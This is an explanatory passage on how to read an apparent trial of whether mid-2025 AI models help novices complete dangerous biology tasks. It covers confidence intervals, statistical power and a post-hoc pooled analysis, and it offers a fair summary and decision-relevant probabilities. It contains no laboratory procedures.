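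The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to settle whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology, so it would be wrong to report that it does not. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.22 to 2.8, so the models might have cut the rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripled it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had.

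The researchers also combined the results of the separate tasks. They estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Reporting this as "AI makes novices 40% more successful" would be just as misleading, because the interval includes both a reduction and a more than twofold increase. The analysis is also weaker evidence than a planned one, because the researchers chose it after seeing the data. The two results are compatible, since someone can do better on individual tasks and still fail to complete the series.

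A fair summary would be:

> The trial did not establish whether access to the models helped novices complete the whole series of tasks. Few people in either group succeeded, and the results are consistent with a large reduction in the success rate, no effect or a large increase. A later analysis suggests that access modestly helped novices with individual tasks, but it does not rule out a small reduction in the success rate or a doubling of it. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer models may give different results.

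Someone deciding on safeguards may need to know more than that the trial found no significant difference. If the uncertainty in the later analysis follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the analysis implies about an 85% chance that the models helped on a typical task and about a 13% chance that they at least doubled the success rate. Those probabilities depend on the statistical model and on a choice made after the trial, but they are still more useful for the decision.
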